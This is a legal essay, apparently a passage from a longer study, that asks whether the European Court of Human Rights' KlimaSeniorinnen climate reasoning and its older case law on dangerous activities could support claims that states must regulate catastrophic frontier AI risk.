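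This reply is better than Eicke allowed. The conditions exclude a lone campaigner and an organisation that dislikes climate policy but represents nobody threatened by climate change. His point about the two tests is stronger, because the majority never fully explained why associations were needed if some individuals could still qualify.

Even so, the majority's defence supports the confined view. Accused of opening the Court to everybody, the majority answered that the conditions were strict and that climate change was special. Each time the Court extended the rule to a new danger, the claim that climate change was special would become less convincing. A judge who accepted the exception for climate change with some hesitation could consistently refuse it for AI.

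### Resistance in Switzerland

Eicke also predicted "lengthy and uncertain execution processes", and so far he has been right. The Court cannot enforce its own judgments. The Committee of Ministers first reviewed Switzerland's progress in March 2025 and, according to Greenpeace, agreed with the association that the country was not doing enough to align its policy with a 1.5°C limit on warming. It kept the case under supervision after a second review that September. KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland and Greenpeace Switzerland (2025) responded that the government had still not produced a credible carbon budget compatible with that limit. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* records that the Committee found implementation insufficient and asked for another report in 2026.

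The Committee had also invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent climate council, but on 30 September 2026 the Swiss government replied that it would not. Boillet and Blattner (*Death by a Thousand Cuts*, 2026) describe this refusal as part of a "pattern of resistance" that began with the judgment. A few days after the government's reply, the association and Greenpeace demanded a tougher line against the government, as Anliker (*Klima-Urteil*, 2026) reported for Greenpeace Switzerland. On 4 December 2026 the Committee asked Switzerland to clarify its intentions, and it will return to the case by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026).

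This record can support an argument for caution. The Court's authority depends on governments complying even when they disagree. If a stable and wealthy democracy can resist for more than two and a half years over climate policy, which it has already promised internationally to pursue, governments may resist harder when the Court tells them to restrain an industry they hope will benefit their economies. Judges who worry about this have a reason to keep *KlimaSeniorinnen* narrow even if they find the distinction between climate change and other dangers unconvincing.

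Switzerland's reluctance may be partly a reaction to a novel judgment, but delay on its own is weak evidence that the Court went too far, and no evidence about what paragraph 499 means. States are also slow to carry out ordinary environmental judgments. In *Di Sarno and Others v. Italy* (2012), the Court ruled against Italy over the collection and disposal of rubbish in Campania, without creating any special rules. Ten years later the Committee of Ministers was still asking Italy to finish removing waste that had piled up before 2009.

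### The AI claim on the confined reading

If the confined reading is correct, an association could not itself complain under Articles 2 and 8 about a government's failure to regulate frontier AI, because the climate exception would not apply. It could act as a member's legal representative, but the member would have to qualify as a victim.

The association could still bring one complaint of its own. As Krenc noted, an organisation that was a party to national proceedings can complain under Article 6 that they were unfair. The association might win on that point if the national courts had dismissed its case without engaging with it. But Article 6 covers disputes about rights that already exist in national law, and it does not entitle anyone to have a court order parliament to legislate. The association could not use it to obtain a new licensing system for large training runs.

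The confined reading has an advantage for the individual member. If the European Court of Human Rights' climate rules apply only to climate change, so does the especially high threshold that the four women failed to meet. The member would instead face the general test for future harm, which the Court restated in paragraph 470. Under that test, the Court examines a violation only after it has happened, except in "highly exceptional circumstances". An applicant who relies on a future violation must go beyond suspicion and conjecture and produce "reasonable and convincing evidence of the likelihood" that it will affect her personally.

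The word "personally" may be less of a problem than it looks. If a catastrophe would kill most of the population, the claimant can easily show that it would probably reach her. The Court does not require her to have been singled out, and in Campania it was prepared to treat long-term residents of ninety municipalities as victims. Under the ordinary rules, a large number of potential victims does not in itself defeat a claim, though a government would certainly object that millions of others could make the same one.

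Likelihood is much harder to show. In *Asselbourg*, people living near the steelworks failed because they had pointed only to the risks inherent in making steel from scrap iron. The Court required a detailed argument that, because the authorities had not taken adequate precautions, damage was probable enough to count as a violation already, and that its consequences were not too remote. Opponents of French nuclear testing in Tahiti had failed to meet a similar standard in 1995, despite submitting a series of scientific reports. A claimant who relied on surveys of AI researchers, or on warnings from AI companies' executives, would be in much the same position as the steelworks' neighbours, with evidence only that an activity is dangerous in general. She would need evidence about particular systems and about the precautions her government had failed to require, and a credible account of how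 that failure could lead to her death.

The exceptions that the Court has recognised do not help the AI claimant much either. The main ones, which Eicke listed, include a person whom the state is about to deport to a country where he may suffer inhuman treatment, and a person who must change his behaviour or risk prosecution under a law he considers unlawful. In both situations the state itself is acting, or threatening to act, against the applicant, whereas the AI claimant complains that the state is failing to restrain other people.

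She might rather rely on *Cannavacciuolo*, where residents won without proving that the pollution had caused their illnesses. But that pollution was already in the soil, water and air, and the government had listed the places it affected. Sefkow-Werner describes the list as a gatekeeper, because applicants from outside the listed municipalities lost even though everyone knew the list was incomplete. Where she lives would not show that she is in danger from a loss of control over AI.

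The position changes once someone has suffered a specific injury. A patient harmed because an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down her hospital could apply to the Court under the ordinary rules. Her case would be about that attack and what the authorities should have done to prevent it, so the Court could decide it without addressing catastrophic risk.

On the confined reading, quite possibly nobody could complain in Strasbourg about catastrophic AI risk until part of the catastrophe had happened. Supporters of that reading can accept this, since the Court itself described the judicial function as "reactive rather than proactive". But the result is uncomfortable even on Eicke's principles, because he was willing to consider an exception where no individual could ever qualify and important rights would otherwise go unprotected. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description better than climate change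 does, because heatwaves already have victims who can go to court. Review after the event would also be of little use, since the disaster may leave few people alive to apply.

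## The view that the reasoning extends to AI where the features match

An AI claimant can concede that the climate rules are only for climate change and still rely on how the European Court of Human Rights arrived at them. The Court compared climate change with the pollution cases behind its existing rules, found differences that mattered, and adapted the rules. The claimant could ask it to make the same comparison for AI. This argument from method has four steps:

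1. The Court adapted its rules for climate change because certain features of the problem made the existing rules work badly.
2. If those features are a reason to adapt the rules in one case, they are also a reason in another, unless some relevant difference separates the two.
3. Frontier AI has some of the same features.
4. The Court therefore has a reason to adapt its rules for AI, as far as those features make the existing rules work badly.

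Searches in early December 2026 found no author who makes this argument for AI, so these steps were constructed from the judgment. The argument supplies a reason to extend the judgment's reasoning to AI, but other considerations may outweigh that reason. Few judges would dispute that they should treat like cases alike. The main difficulty is deciding whether frontier AI is like climate change in the respects that mattered in the judgment.

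### Copying the rules or repeating the exercise

People who hope that *KlimaSeniorinnen* will help with AI may want either of two things, which they often confuse. One is for the Court to apply its climate rules to AI unchanged, including the conditions for associations, the high threshold for individuals and the list of duties in paragraph 550, with some measure of AI risk in place of carbon. The Court's reasoning in paragraph 422 counts against this. Training an AI model differs from heating a house at least as much as heating a house differs from running a waste dump, so copying the climate rules for AI would repeat the mistake that the Court avoided by not copying its pollution rules for climate change.

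The other request is for the Court to do for AI what it did for climate change, by listing how AI differs from the dangers it already knows and adapting its rules as far as those differences require. Paragraph 422 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* does not rule this out. The Court gave its reasons for treating climate change separately but did not say that no other danger could justify separate treatment. Even the Chamber in *Cannavacciuolo*, which refused to copy the rule on associations, went on to consider whether anything else justified an exception.

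Extending the climate reasoning to AI could also work against claimants. The Court was strict with individuals in climate cases because virtually anybody could be a potential victim, and the same could be true of a loss of control over AI. The Court might therefore set a special threshold for individuals in AI cases too. If it again required unusually high exposure to the danger, nobody could meet that threshold for a risk that threatens everyone alike. Individuals would then be worse off than under the ordinary test for future harm, and claims could proceed only if the Court also let associations sue.

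### Support in the judgment and beyond it

The most general support comes from paragraph 434, where the Court relied on the idea that the Convention is a living instrument. In paragraph 455 the Court repeated a warning from *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), a case about same-sex couples, that without a "dynamic and evolutive approach" it might become an obstacle to reform.

Schukking, then the Dutch judge on the Court, gave further examples from outside environmental law in a November 2025 lecture, *A house of Stories* (2026). In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a man who had been violent towards his wife shot their eight-year-old son at school. The Court had long required authorities to act when they knew of a real and immediate risk to someone's life, and in *Kurt* it adapted this duty to domestic violence, which builds up over time and out of sight. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United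 Kingdom* (2025), three politicians complained that their government had not done enough about Russian interference in elections. The Court had never dealt with foreign interference on that scale. It accepted that the right to free elections may require a state to take protective measures and keep them under review, but found no violation.

The claim in *Bradshaw* is quite close to the AI claim. The danger came largely from actors abroad, its effects were hard to measure, and the applicants blamed their own government for failing to guard against it. But neither *Bradshaw* nor *Kurt* changed the rules on standing, which determine who may complain. Senay Kurt had lost her son, and the three politicians in *Bradshaw* were newly elected members of parliament complaining about elections. Both cases show that the Court will adapt a state's duties to a new danger, but the climate judgment is a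 much better authority for adapting the rules on standing.

The Court said in paragraph 461 that judges must not apply the victim requirement for standing in a "rigid, mechanical and inflexible way". It cited, among other cases, *Albert and Others v. Hungary* (2020), which concerned shareholders in banks, so the principle is not specific to the environment. The shareholders still failed to qualify as victims, so the principle does not guarantee standing. In paragraph 482 the Court repeated that an excessively formalistic reading would make the protection of rights illusory, and it then adapted the test.

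Paragraph 479 is more useful to an AI claimant, because there the Court explained why victim status needed a special approach. The usual complaint concerns identifiable people, but these complaints concerned failures in general measures, such as missing legislation, that affected the population at large. This explanation would apply equally well to the lack of a licensing law for frontier AI.

The claimant relies less on *KlimaSeniorinnen* to establish the state's duties, because the Court normally requires states to fit regulation to the danger. In paragraph 538(a), summarising its older environmental cases, the Court said that regulations must suit the specific features of the activity, particularly the level of risk, and must cover its licensing, operation, security and supervision. It applied the same idea to climate change in paragraph 547. An opponent can fairly reply that if the older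 cases already required this, the claimant does not need *KlimaSeniorinnen* for this part of the case.

*In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2025) questions whether the special features of climate change had much influence on the duties. Stoyanova finds that the Court clearly adapted its reasoning to climate change when deciding who counted as a victim, but that it is unclear how it did so when deciding what Switzerland had to do. For instance, the Court observed that individuals would have to share the burden of climate policy and that suitable measures vary between countries, but it did not explain how either observation affected Switzerland's obligations. It started from general duties to adopt a regulatory framework, apply it, inform the public and follow a decent decision-making process, which Stoyanova considers so abstract that they were not difficult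 to accept.

If Stoyanova is right, such duties would extend easily to AI but would give the claimant little. A government that had passed an AI law, enforced it and published its risk assessments might already comply. The features would matter mainly for standing.

### How frontier AI compares

The Court set out the distinctive features of climate change in paragraphs 416 to 421, and each can be compared with frontier AI.

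| Feature | Climate change, as the Court described it | Frontier AI | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Emissions come from a multitude of sources | No match | A small number of companies train the most capable models |
| Harmlessness of the ordinary product | Carbon dioxide is not toxic at ordinary concentrations | Partial match | Most uses of AI harm nobody, but harmless uses do not add up to a catastrophe as tonnes of carbon dioxide do |
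| Unpredictable chain of effects | Emissions do harm through a long chain that is hard to predict | Match | Nobody can say when, where or by what route misuse or loss of control would do its harm |
| Spread across society | Emissions come from basic activities such as housing, transport and farming | Partial match | People use AI in many parts of life, but training a frontier model is a specialised activity |
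| Change needed in many sectors | Whole economies have to decarbonise | No match | Rules for developers and their data centres could reduce much of the danger at its source |
| Irreversibility | Some of the harm may be irreversible | Match | Nobody could undo human extinction |
| Burden on future generations | Later generations will suffer more and have no say now | Partial match | They could lose everything, but a catastrophe within a few years would strike living voters first |

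Human rights officials also describe AI as a concentrated industry. In the keynote lecture *Reclaiming international human rights law amid conflict and volatility*, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights warned of power and wealth moving to "less than 10 companies". Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). This concentration is inconvenient for a claimant who wants special rules, because the first difference the Court listed was that climate change has no specific source.

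The conclusions about sources and sectors could change. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. If dangerous abilities spread this way, there would be many more sources, and licensing a few companies would no longer be enough. Hospitals, banks and laboratories would all need better defences. AI would then be considerably more like climate change, though much of the best opportunity to prevent the harm would have passed.

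Climate change and catastrophic AI risk are also unpredictable in different ways. Scientists have observed how emissions lead to heatwaves, and their uncertainty is mainly about when and where particular events will occur. But some of the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe have never happened. The unpredictability that makes existing rules hard to apply therefore also makes the danger hard to prove.

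Frontier AI resembles climate change mostly in how the harm would reach people and whether anyone could undo it, and differs mostly in where the danger comes from and what a government would have to regulate. The comparison therefore supports standing for associations more strongly than it supports new duties. When the Court let associations bring climate cases, it cited the cost and complexity of the litigation and the large number of people the outcome would affect (paragraph 497). AI litigation would be similarly expensive and complex, and would affect at least as many people.

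The Court also relied on the Aarhus Convention, which has no counterpart for AI. This difference is limited, because the Court acknowledged in paragraph 494 that the Convention does not cover climate litigation either, and drew on it as a treaty about a related subject. But the Court also had a survey of national law, which suggested that an environmental association could, at least in theory, bring a climate case in most member states. An AI claimant would want a similar survey for digital rights organisations, and its results might be less favourable.

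Climate and AI also differ in how strictly the Court would review a government's choices. In paragraph 542 it gave several reasons for attaching considerable weight to climate protection, including the severity and possible irreversibility of the harm, its global reach, and states' generally inadequate record over several decades. A claimant could say much the same about the severity and reach of an AI catastrophe, but she could not point to decades of neglect, because frontier AI has not existed long enough.

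### Whether the victims have a political voice

The Court's argument about future generations works for climate change because the people who will bear a growing share of the harm have no part in today's decisions. Whether it also works for AI depends largely on when a catastrophe would happen and what would remain afterward.

If an AI catastrophe came within five years, nearly all the people it killed would be people alive today, and the adults among them can mostly vote. If they elect a government that accepts the risk, a court that intervenes is overruling the people who would suffer, which is much harder to defend than speaking for people who cannot yet take part. Children are an exception, and the Court did mention the different generations now living in paragraph 420. But children cannot vote on road safety or public debt either, so their position does not distinguish AI from those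 issues.

In *Ecospheres of Justice and Democracy*, Eckes argues that governments tend to favour the short-term interests of current voters, whereas adequate climate policy must also take account of future generations, disadvantaged groups and people in other countries. Eckes thinks courts can help correct this bias. Some of this applies to AI even if the danger is close. The benefits of a new model arrive immediately and the catastrophe may never happen, so a government may be tempted to take the risk. But the argument is strongest where the people who decide are not the people who would be harmed, and these groups overlap more when the harm would come soon.

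The blind spot about other countries remains. A voter in Lyon has no say over American AI law, even if its failure could kill her. After *Duarte Agostinho*, however, she would have to bring her claim against France, whose parliament she helps elect.

Extinction would make the loss to later generations total, because they would never exist. If the argument depends on the size of the loss, it is stronger for AI than for climate change. But the Court wrote about a burden that people will bear, and people who never exist can't bear a burden. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can be wronged by never coming into existence, and the Court had no reason to address the question.

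The claimant's best answer is that the Court mentioned future generations to explain why the political process may fail, not to treat them as holders of rights. A parliament that risks preventing all later generations from existing for a few years of economic growth has failed in the same way, but more seriously. This is sound as an argument about politics, but accepting it would require judges to give weight to people who may never be born, which is more than the climate case required.

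The argument fits best if people survive but cannot recover control, or live on in a society that the catastrophe has ruined. Those born later would then suffer from a decision they had no part in and could not reverse. Judge Pavli, writing on Verfassungsblog, compared inadequate climate action to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, and the comparison suits these outcomes well. A claimant could lose this point and still have a case on Pavli's view of association standing.

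An applicant would face a trade-off in saying when the catastrophe will come. The sooner she says it will come, the easier it is to show that she is in danger herself, but the harder it is to say that the victims have no vote.

### Published comparisons of climate and AI claims

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) comes closest to a published defence of this view, but its argument is different. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the right to life in international human rights law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce existential risk. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under this principle, states must act against a potentially severe danger even without conclusive evidence of its probability. Climate litigants have invoked it before international human rights tribunals, and they see "equal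 potential" for litigants concerned about AI.

This argument does not require AI to resemble climate change structurally, so the mixed verdicts in the table do not weaken it. Its weakness in Strasbourg is that it relies heavily on precaution. The Court has not adopted a strong precautionary principle in its environmental cases, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it had ample evidence that the danger was real.

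Stoyanova comes closer to the argument from method and suggests that the new approach to standing could matter in many other areas where harm is systemic and has "compound causes", but leaves the question for separate study. A gradual loss of control of AI, to which many developers and users contributed, would fit that description, but a disaster caused by one company's model would fit it less well.

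On the other side, Kinander argues in *Cyclopes on the Bench* that climate litigation has exposed a deep mismatch between how courts are designed and what such cases require of them. Kinander's subject is climate change, but the objection is at least as serious for AI, because the technology can change completely while a case is pending. More than seven years passed between the Swiss women's first letter to their government and the judgment. An AI claim that began in December 2026 and took as long would end in April 2034.

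Other sources discuss climate change and digital technology together without taking a position on whether the Court's reasoning extends to AI. Maastricht University's *Theo van Boven Lecture 2025* (2025) announced a talk on whether litigation is a good response to environmental and digital crises, by Christiaan van Veen, a human rights lawyer who has worked on climate litigation against Shell. *Confronting risks at the intersection of climate change and artificial intelligence* (Sander, 2025) is about the dangers of relying on AI to address climate change.

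In a speech to governments in September 2026, Türk called for urgent safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI, as Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. But the High Commissioner's office had also intervened in *KlimaSeniorinnen* and argued that applicants can be individually affected even when much of the population is too. It could make the same argument in an AI case. Schukking, discussing privacy, discrimination and the new European rules on AI, said that no case on that topic had yet reached Strasbourg but that it seemed "just to be a matter of time".

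### Special rules for every grave risk

The main objection to the argument from method is that it has no obvious limit. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and antibiotic resistance are all grave dangers, and a competent lawyer could find something special about each. If the Court tailored its rules every time, governments would learn what the Convention required of them only after losing a case, and applicants could not know in advance whether they were entitled to complain. The Court is aware of the problem. In paragraph 476, it recalled the need to interpret the conditions for bringing a case consistently, even while explaining why it sometimes makes exceptions.

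The best reply is that the Court's test was not how serious the harm is. In paragraph 415 the Court identified the assumptions behind its environmental rules, which are that there is a specific source, identifiable victims and a state able to act at the source. These could support a general rule that the Court would adapt its existing rules only where one of these assumptions fails and even obvious failures by the state would otherwise escape review, and only as far as necessary to solve that problem.

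Such a rule would treat some grave dangers differently from others. An accident at a nuclear power station could be catastrophic, but the ordinary rules would apply because everyone knows where the station is, who runs it and who lives nearby. The case for special treatment is stronger for antibiotic resistance than for frontier AI, because resistance develops through millions of prescriptions and the use of antibiotics on farms, most of which do no visible harm, and nobody can say in advance whom a resistant infection will kill.

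A regulator can identify the companies that train frontier AI models and act on them directly, but nobody can identify a limited group of people who are at risk. The reply therefore supports an adapted rule on who may complain, but gives much less support to an adapted rule on what the state must do.

Opponents can fairly object that the test is vague, because assumptions fail by degrees and judges will disagree about how much failure is enough. But the Court already makes judgments of degree when it decides whether pollution is severe enough to engage Article 8. A more practical difficulty is that the Court has never stated such a test. Until it does, a Chamber that prefers not to extend the climate rules can decline simply because AI is not climate change.

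## The view that AI claims belong under the older case law on dangerous activities

A claimant who expects the European Court of Human Rights to distinguish AI from climate change could rely instead on its older cases about dangerous activities. In paragraph 415 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court described the ordinary environmental case as one where harm comes from a specific source, at which the state can act. Frontier AI seems to fit this description because only a few identifiable companies train it. On this view, the claimant doesn't need the exception the Court made for climate change, because states already have a duty to control private activities that could kill people.

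The older cases impose strong duties on states, but applicants have mostly won under them after an accident. Those who complained about the risk of a nuclear disaster lost without any court examining whether the state had done enough to prevent one.

### A rubbish tip, a gold mine and two gas terminals

The leading case is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004. Four district councils in Istanbul had used a rubbish tip in Ümraniye since the 1970s, and people had built a slum around it without permission. According to Housing Rights Watch's *Öneryildiz v. Turquie*, an expert report of May 1991 warned the authorities that nobody had taken certain precautions at the tip. One danger was methane, which decomposing rubbish gives off. The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, and the refuse buried nearby houses. E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz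 v Turkey* puts the death toll at 39, including nine relatives of the applicant, Maşallah Öneryıldız.

The Court found a breach of Article 2, the right to life. The authorities knew or ought to have known that the residents were in real and immediate danger, but they had not installed a system to extract the gas or warned anyone. Turkey objected that the residents had settled there illegally, but the Court rejected this excuse because the authorities had let them stay for years.

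A claimant in an AI case would rely mainly on how broadly the Court stated the duty. The duty covers "any activity, whether public or not" that could endanger life, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, and applies with particular force to dangerous industrial activities. The claimant therefore would not have to show that AI is an environmental problem. The state must have laws and authorities that can deter threats to life, including the rules on licensing and supervision that the Court restated in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and it must tell the public about the risk.

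The Grand Chamber also remarked in *Öneryıldız* that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to explain such disasters. With frontier AI, the developer usually has this knowledge. A government that has never required companies to report their test results may sincerely say it did not know a model was dangerous. But the standard in *Öneryıldız* includes what the authorities ought to have known, so a claimant could argue that the lack of a reporting rule is part of the government's failure.

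In the Turkish case, an expert had identified the danger before anyone died, so *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) is more useful where the science is uncertain. A company at Baia Mare used cyanide to extract gold, and on 30 January 2000 a dam at the mine burst. About 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped, according to a United Nations study described in InforMEA's *Affaire Tătar v. Roumanie*. The Council of Europe recounts that the poison reached the Tisza and the Danube, and that Hungary estimated it killed 1,000 tonnes of fish.

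Vasile Tătar and his son Paul, who had asthma, lived near the mine. They could not prove that cyanide had made Paul's asthma worse, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a breach of Article 8. According to InforMEA, the serious and material risk to their health was enough to oblige Romania to assess the danger, both when it granted the operating permit and after the accident. ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) observed that the ruling further specified states' duties on precaution and public information.

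Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely on the precautionary principle, which the Court referred to in *Tătar*, to argue that states must regulate AI before the danger is certain. But the uncertainty in *Tătar* was quite narrow. A dam had already burst, and nobody doubted that cyanide is poisonous. The parties disagreed about what a particular exposure had done to a particular person. When a claimant fears a loss of control over AI, it is uncertain whether the event can happen at all, and *Tătar* does not show that the precautionary principle can overcome that much uncertainty. The Court used the principle to support a duty to investigate and to protect people from a known hazard, not a duty to forbid anything that might conceivably prove disastrous.

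*Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012) concerned the risk of an accident that had not happened. The British authorities had approved two liquefied natural gas terminals in the Welsh port of Milford Haven. Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile, who lived there, complained that nobody had properly assessed what would happen if ships collided or gas escaped in the harbour. The Court accepted that the potential risks brought the complaint within Article 8 but found no breach, because a detailed system of regulation covered the terminals, the authorities had obtained extensive reports, and the applicants had been able to get information and challenge the decisions in court.

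Of these cases, *Hardy and Maile* is the most encouraging for an AI claimant on whether she may complain, because it shows that Article 8 can cover a disaster that may never happen. But her chances of winning are perhaps weakest under it, because it also shows how a government can defend itself by producing its regulations and risk assessments. She would do better against a government that had let companies train ever more capable models without inspecting their security or commissioning any assessment.

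### The nuclear cases

The older cases also include three on nuclear risk, and the applicants lost all of them.

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In *Tauira v. France*, nineteen people from French Polynesia complained under Articles 2, 3 and 8, among others, to the European Commission of Human Rights, which filtered applications to the Court at the time. They feared that the tests would contaminate the food chain or even break open Mururoa, the atoll where France held them. They filed scientific reports, and France filed others that contradicted them.

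In December 1995 the Commission held that none of the nineteen applicants was a victim. Applying the general test for future harm, it said that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough and that it was not its role to rule on the scientific validity of the reports, according to European Sources Online. The applicants also could not rely on the dangers inherent in nuclear energy, since many human activities create risks. They had to explain in detail how inadequate precautions made damage probable, the same standard the Court later applied to the steelworks' neighbours in *Asselbourg*.

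The Commission noted that France had moved its tests underground in 1975, which had greatly reduced the risk of contamination. The only undisputed accident since then was in 1979, when technicians had to explode a device at a shallower depth than planned. The Commission found that the applicants had not shown that France had failed to take the necessary precautions against another such accident. Scientists disagreed so much about whether the atoll might fracture that the applicants could not rely on that possibility to show that they were victims. Some applicants lived more than 1,000 kilometres away and feared contamination only through migrating fish, a risk the Commission thought too remote.

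The applicants were partly responsible for the result, because some said that earlier tests had made them ill but supplied no medical records. Better records would have helped with past harm, but not with the fracture of the atoll, where the obstacle was that experts disagreed.

The other two nuclear cases concerned power stations in Switzerland and the right of access to a court. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the operator of the Mühleberg station asked for an indefinite extension of its licence and permission to produce 10% more power. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, received more than 28,000 objections. Ten of the objectors, who lived within four or five kilometres of the reactor, argued that it had serious and irreparable construction defects. In December 1992 the Federal Council rejected the objections and extended the licence for ten years. Swiss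 law allowed no appeal to a court.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the residents were victims, that Swiss law protected their physical integrity and that the dispute was genuine. But Article 6 applies only if the outcome of the proceedings is directly decisive for the applicant's right. The Court found that the residents had not shown that they themselves faced a danger from the reactor that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent". It therefore considered the benefit of any extra safety measures hypothetical, and the connection between the licence and the residents' rights "too tenuous and remote". It held, by twelve votes to eight, that they had no right under Article 6 to have a court review the licence.

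Judge Pettiti, in a dissent joined by six other judges, asked whether the local population would "first have to be irradiated" before they could use a legal remedy. The authorities had already given the residents iodine tablets, because some accidents would leave no time to hand them out. The majority did not discuss the tablets, but Pettiti quoted the residents' argument that the tablets set them apart from the rest of the population. He would have used the case to strengthen the precautionary principle.

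*Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000) was a second attempt, with stronger evidence. People living near the Beznau II reactor submitted a report by a German institute, which found the reactor's safety systems seriously flawed compared with those of more modern reactors. For example, back-up components were not physically separate or protected from fire. The applicants also asked the Court to change its test, arguing that someone who asks only for a hearing should have to prove only that the risk is serious. Otherwise, they said, she must prove her whole case before any judge will hear it.

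The Court kept its test and rejected the claim by twelve votes to five. It relied on two Swiss safety bodies that were independent of the operator, and on international inspectors who had found the plant in very satisfactory condition. It noted that the applicants seemed to be complaining about nuclear power in general, and said that how best to regulate it was "a policy decision for each Contracting State". The applicants had also relied on Article 13, which guarantees a remedy to anyone with an arguable complaint under the Convention. The Court held that they had no arguable complaint about the licence under Articles 2 or 8, again because the connection was too remote.

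The five dissenting judges thought it "virtually impossible" to prove imminent danger from an inherently dangerous installation, because nobody had foreseen the earlier catastrophes elsewhere.

### Low probability and very great harm

These are the closest precedents for catastrophic AI risk. In each case the applicants feared a disaster that might well never happen but would be terrible if it did. Experts disagreed about the danger, and the government had considered the matter and decided to go ahead. A person who complains that her state allows the training of frontier models would be in much the same position, and it would be just as easy to object that she is really asking judges to set technology policy.

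Under the Court's test, great severity does not make up for low probability. Suppose a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50,000 people. On average, it causes half a death a year. If the accident would instead kill five million, the average rises to 50 deaths a year, but the accident is no more imminent. A test that requires a danger to be serious, specific and imminent treats both cases alike. Catastrophic AI risk is worrying largely because of the number of people who might die, so such a test leaves out much of the claimant's case.

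She has three possible answers. One is that the Swiss cases concerned access to a court, not whether the state had protected anyone's life. This is correct but helps her only partly, because the Court's ruling on Article 13 in *Athanassoglou* extended the remoteness objection to Articles 2 and 8.

The law under Article 8 has moved in the applicants' favour since the nuclear cases. In *Hardy and Maile*, the Court allowed a complaint about an accident that had not happened, and the Grand Chamber confirmed in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that exposure to a serious environmental risk can be enough. According to a Verfassungsblog post of 27 November 2025 on French nuclear testing, such tests now count as an ordinary hazardous activity, and exposure to a serious risk to life suffices without proof of illness. In *Association Burestop 55 and Others v. France*, the Court held that French judges had restricted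 an association's access to court too severely by excluding nuclear hazards from its field of action. These developments do not overrule the nuclear cases. The association in *Burestop 55* was disputing the accuracy of information about radioactive waste, not asking for protection from an accident, and people exposed to fallout are complaining about an explosion that has already happened.

The third answer concerns Switzerland's evidence. The Beznau operator had submitted a safety analysis, independent inspectors had reviewed it, and a probability calculation had suggested that a nuclear accident was unlikely. The Court could reasonably prefer this to the German report. A state that has no AI inspectorate and has commissioned no such analysis cannot defend itself in the same way. The claimant might still fail to show that the danger is imminent, but the state would have no evidence that it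 is remote. It seems wrong for a government to benefit from knowing less than the Swiss authorities did. *Tătar* gives a court a reason not to allow this, because Romania was at fault there largely for failing to assess the danger properly.

### Oil exploration in the Barents Sea

The duty to find out about a danger in advance is therefore the most promising part of the older case law for AI claims. Its fullest recent statement is in a climate case, *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, which a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on 28 October 2025.

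In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, the youth organisation Young Friends of the Earth and six young people complained that Norway had not first assessed the effect on the climate, particularly the emissions from burning the exported fuel. The companies later gave up all ten licences, but the Chamber did not think this made the complaint pointless. It said that the right to information about a planned activity exists to prevent harm, so it does not depend on whether the risk later materialises.

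The Chamber applied the climate tests for standing and admitted only the two organisations. Three of the young people belonged to the Sámi, an indigenous people whose way of life climate change threatens, but the Chamber did not consider their personal hardships intense enough. Others described anxiety or grief about the climate but supplied no medical certificates. Greenpeace Nordic qualified even though it has supporters and donors rather than members.

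The Chamber held that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity, it must ensure "an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment in good faith", based on the best available science. For oil and gas projects, the assessment must at least estimate the emissions, including those from fuel burned abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their climate obligations and consult the public while all options are still open.

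Norway had not done all this before it granted the licences, but the Chamber unanimously found no breach. Under Norwegian law, the government opens an area, licenses exploration, and later approves or rejects a production plan. A company with an exploration licence has no legitimate expectation that the government will approve production. The Chamber thought a full assessment at the production stage could remedy the earlier omissions. It relied on the government's assurances, a ruling by the EFTA Court, which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway, and the Norwegian Supreme Court's statement that the authorities must refuse a plan if the climate and environment require it.

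Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, welcome the inclusion of exported emissions but object that the full assessment comes too late. They point out that by then companies have found the oil and are ready to extract it, so a duty to prevent harm becomes a duty to correct it afterwards. They also criticise the Chamber for checking only the procedure and not asking whether further oil exploration is compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

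### Whether the duty to assess depends on climate change

Much of the language in *Greenpeace Nordic* ties the duty to climate change. The assessment protects the right established in *KlimaSeniorinnen* to effective protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change. The Chamber supported the duty with recent opinions of four other international courts, including the International Court of Justice, on climate change and environmental assessment. When it explained why it did not fault the Norwegian judges for failing to anticipate its approach, it called the climate rules "a new and special regime". A government defending against an AI claim would quote that phrase to argue that the duty is limited to climate change.

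But the Chamber built the duty partly from older case law. It started from the environmental cases in which the Court had reviewed how authorities reach decisions, and added the precautionary principle and the grave and irreversible nature of the risk. Sixteen years earlier, *Tătar* had required Romania to assess the risks of a gold mine when it granted the permit, and that judgment did not refer to a climate regime. When the Chamber considered whether exploration could lead to harm, it compared the project with the gas terminals in *Hardy and Maile*.

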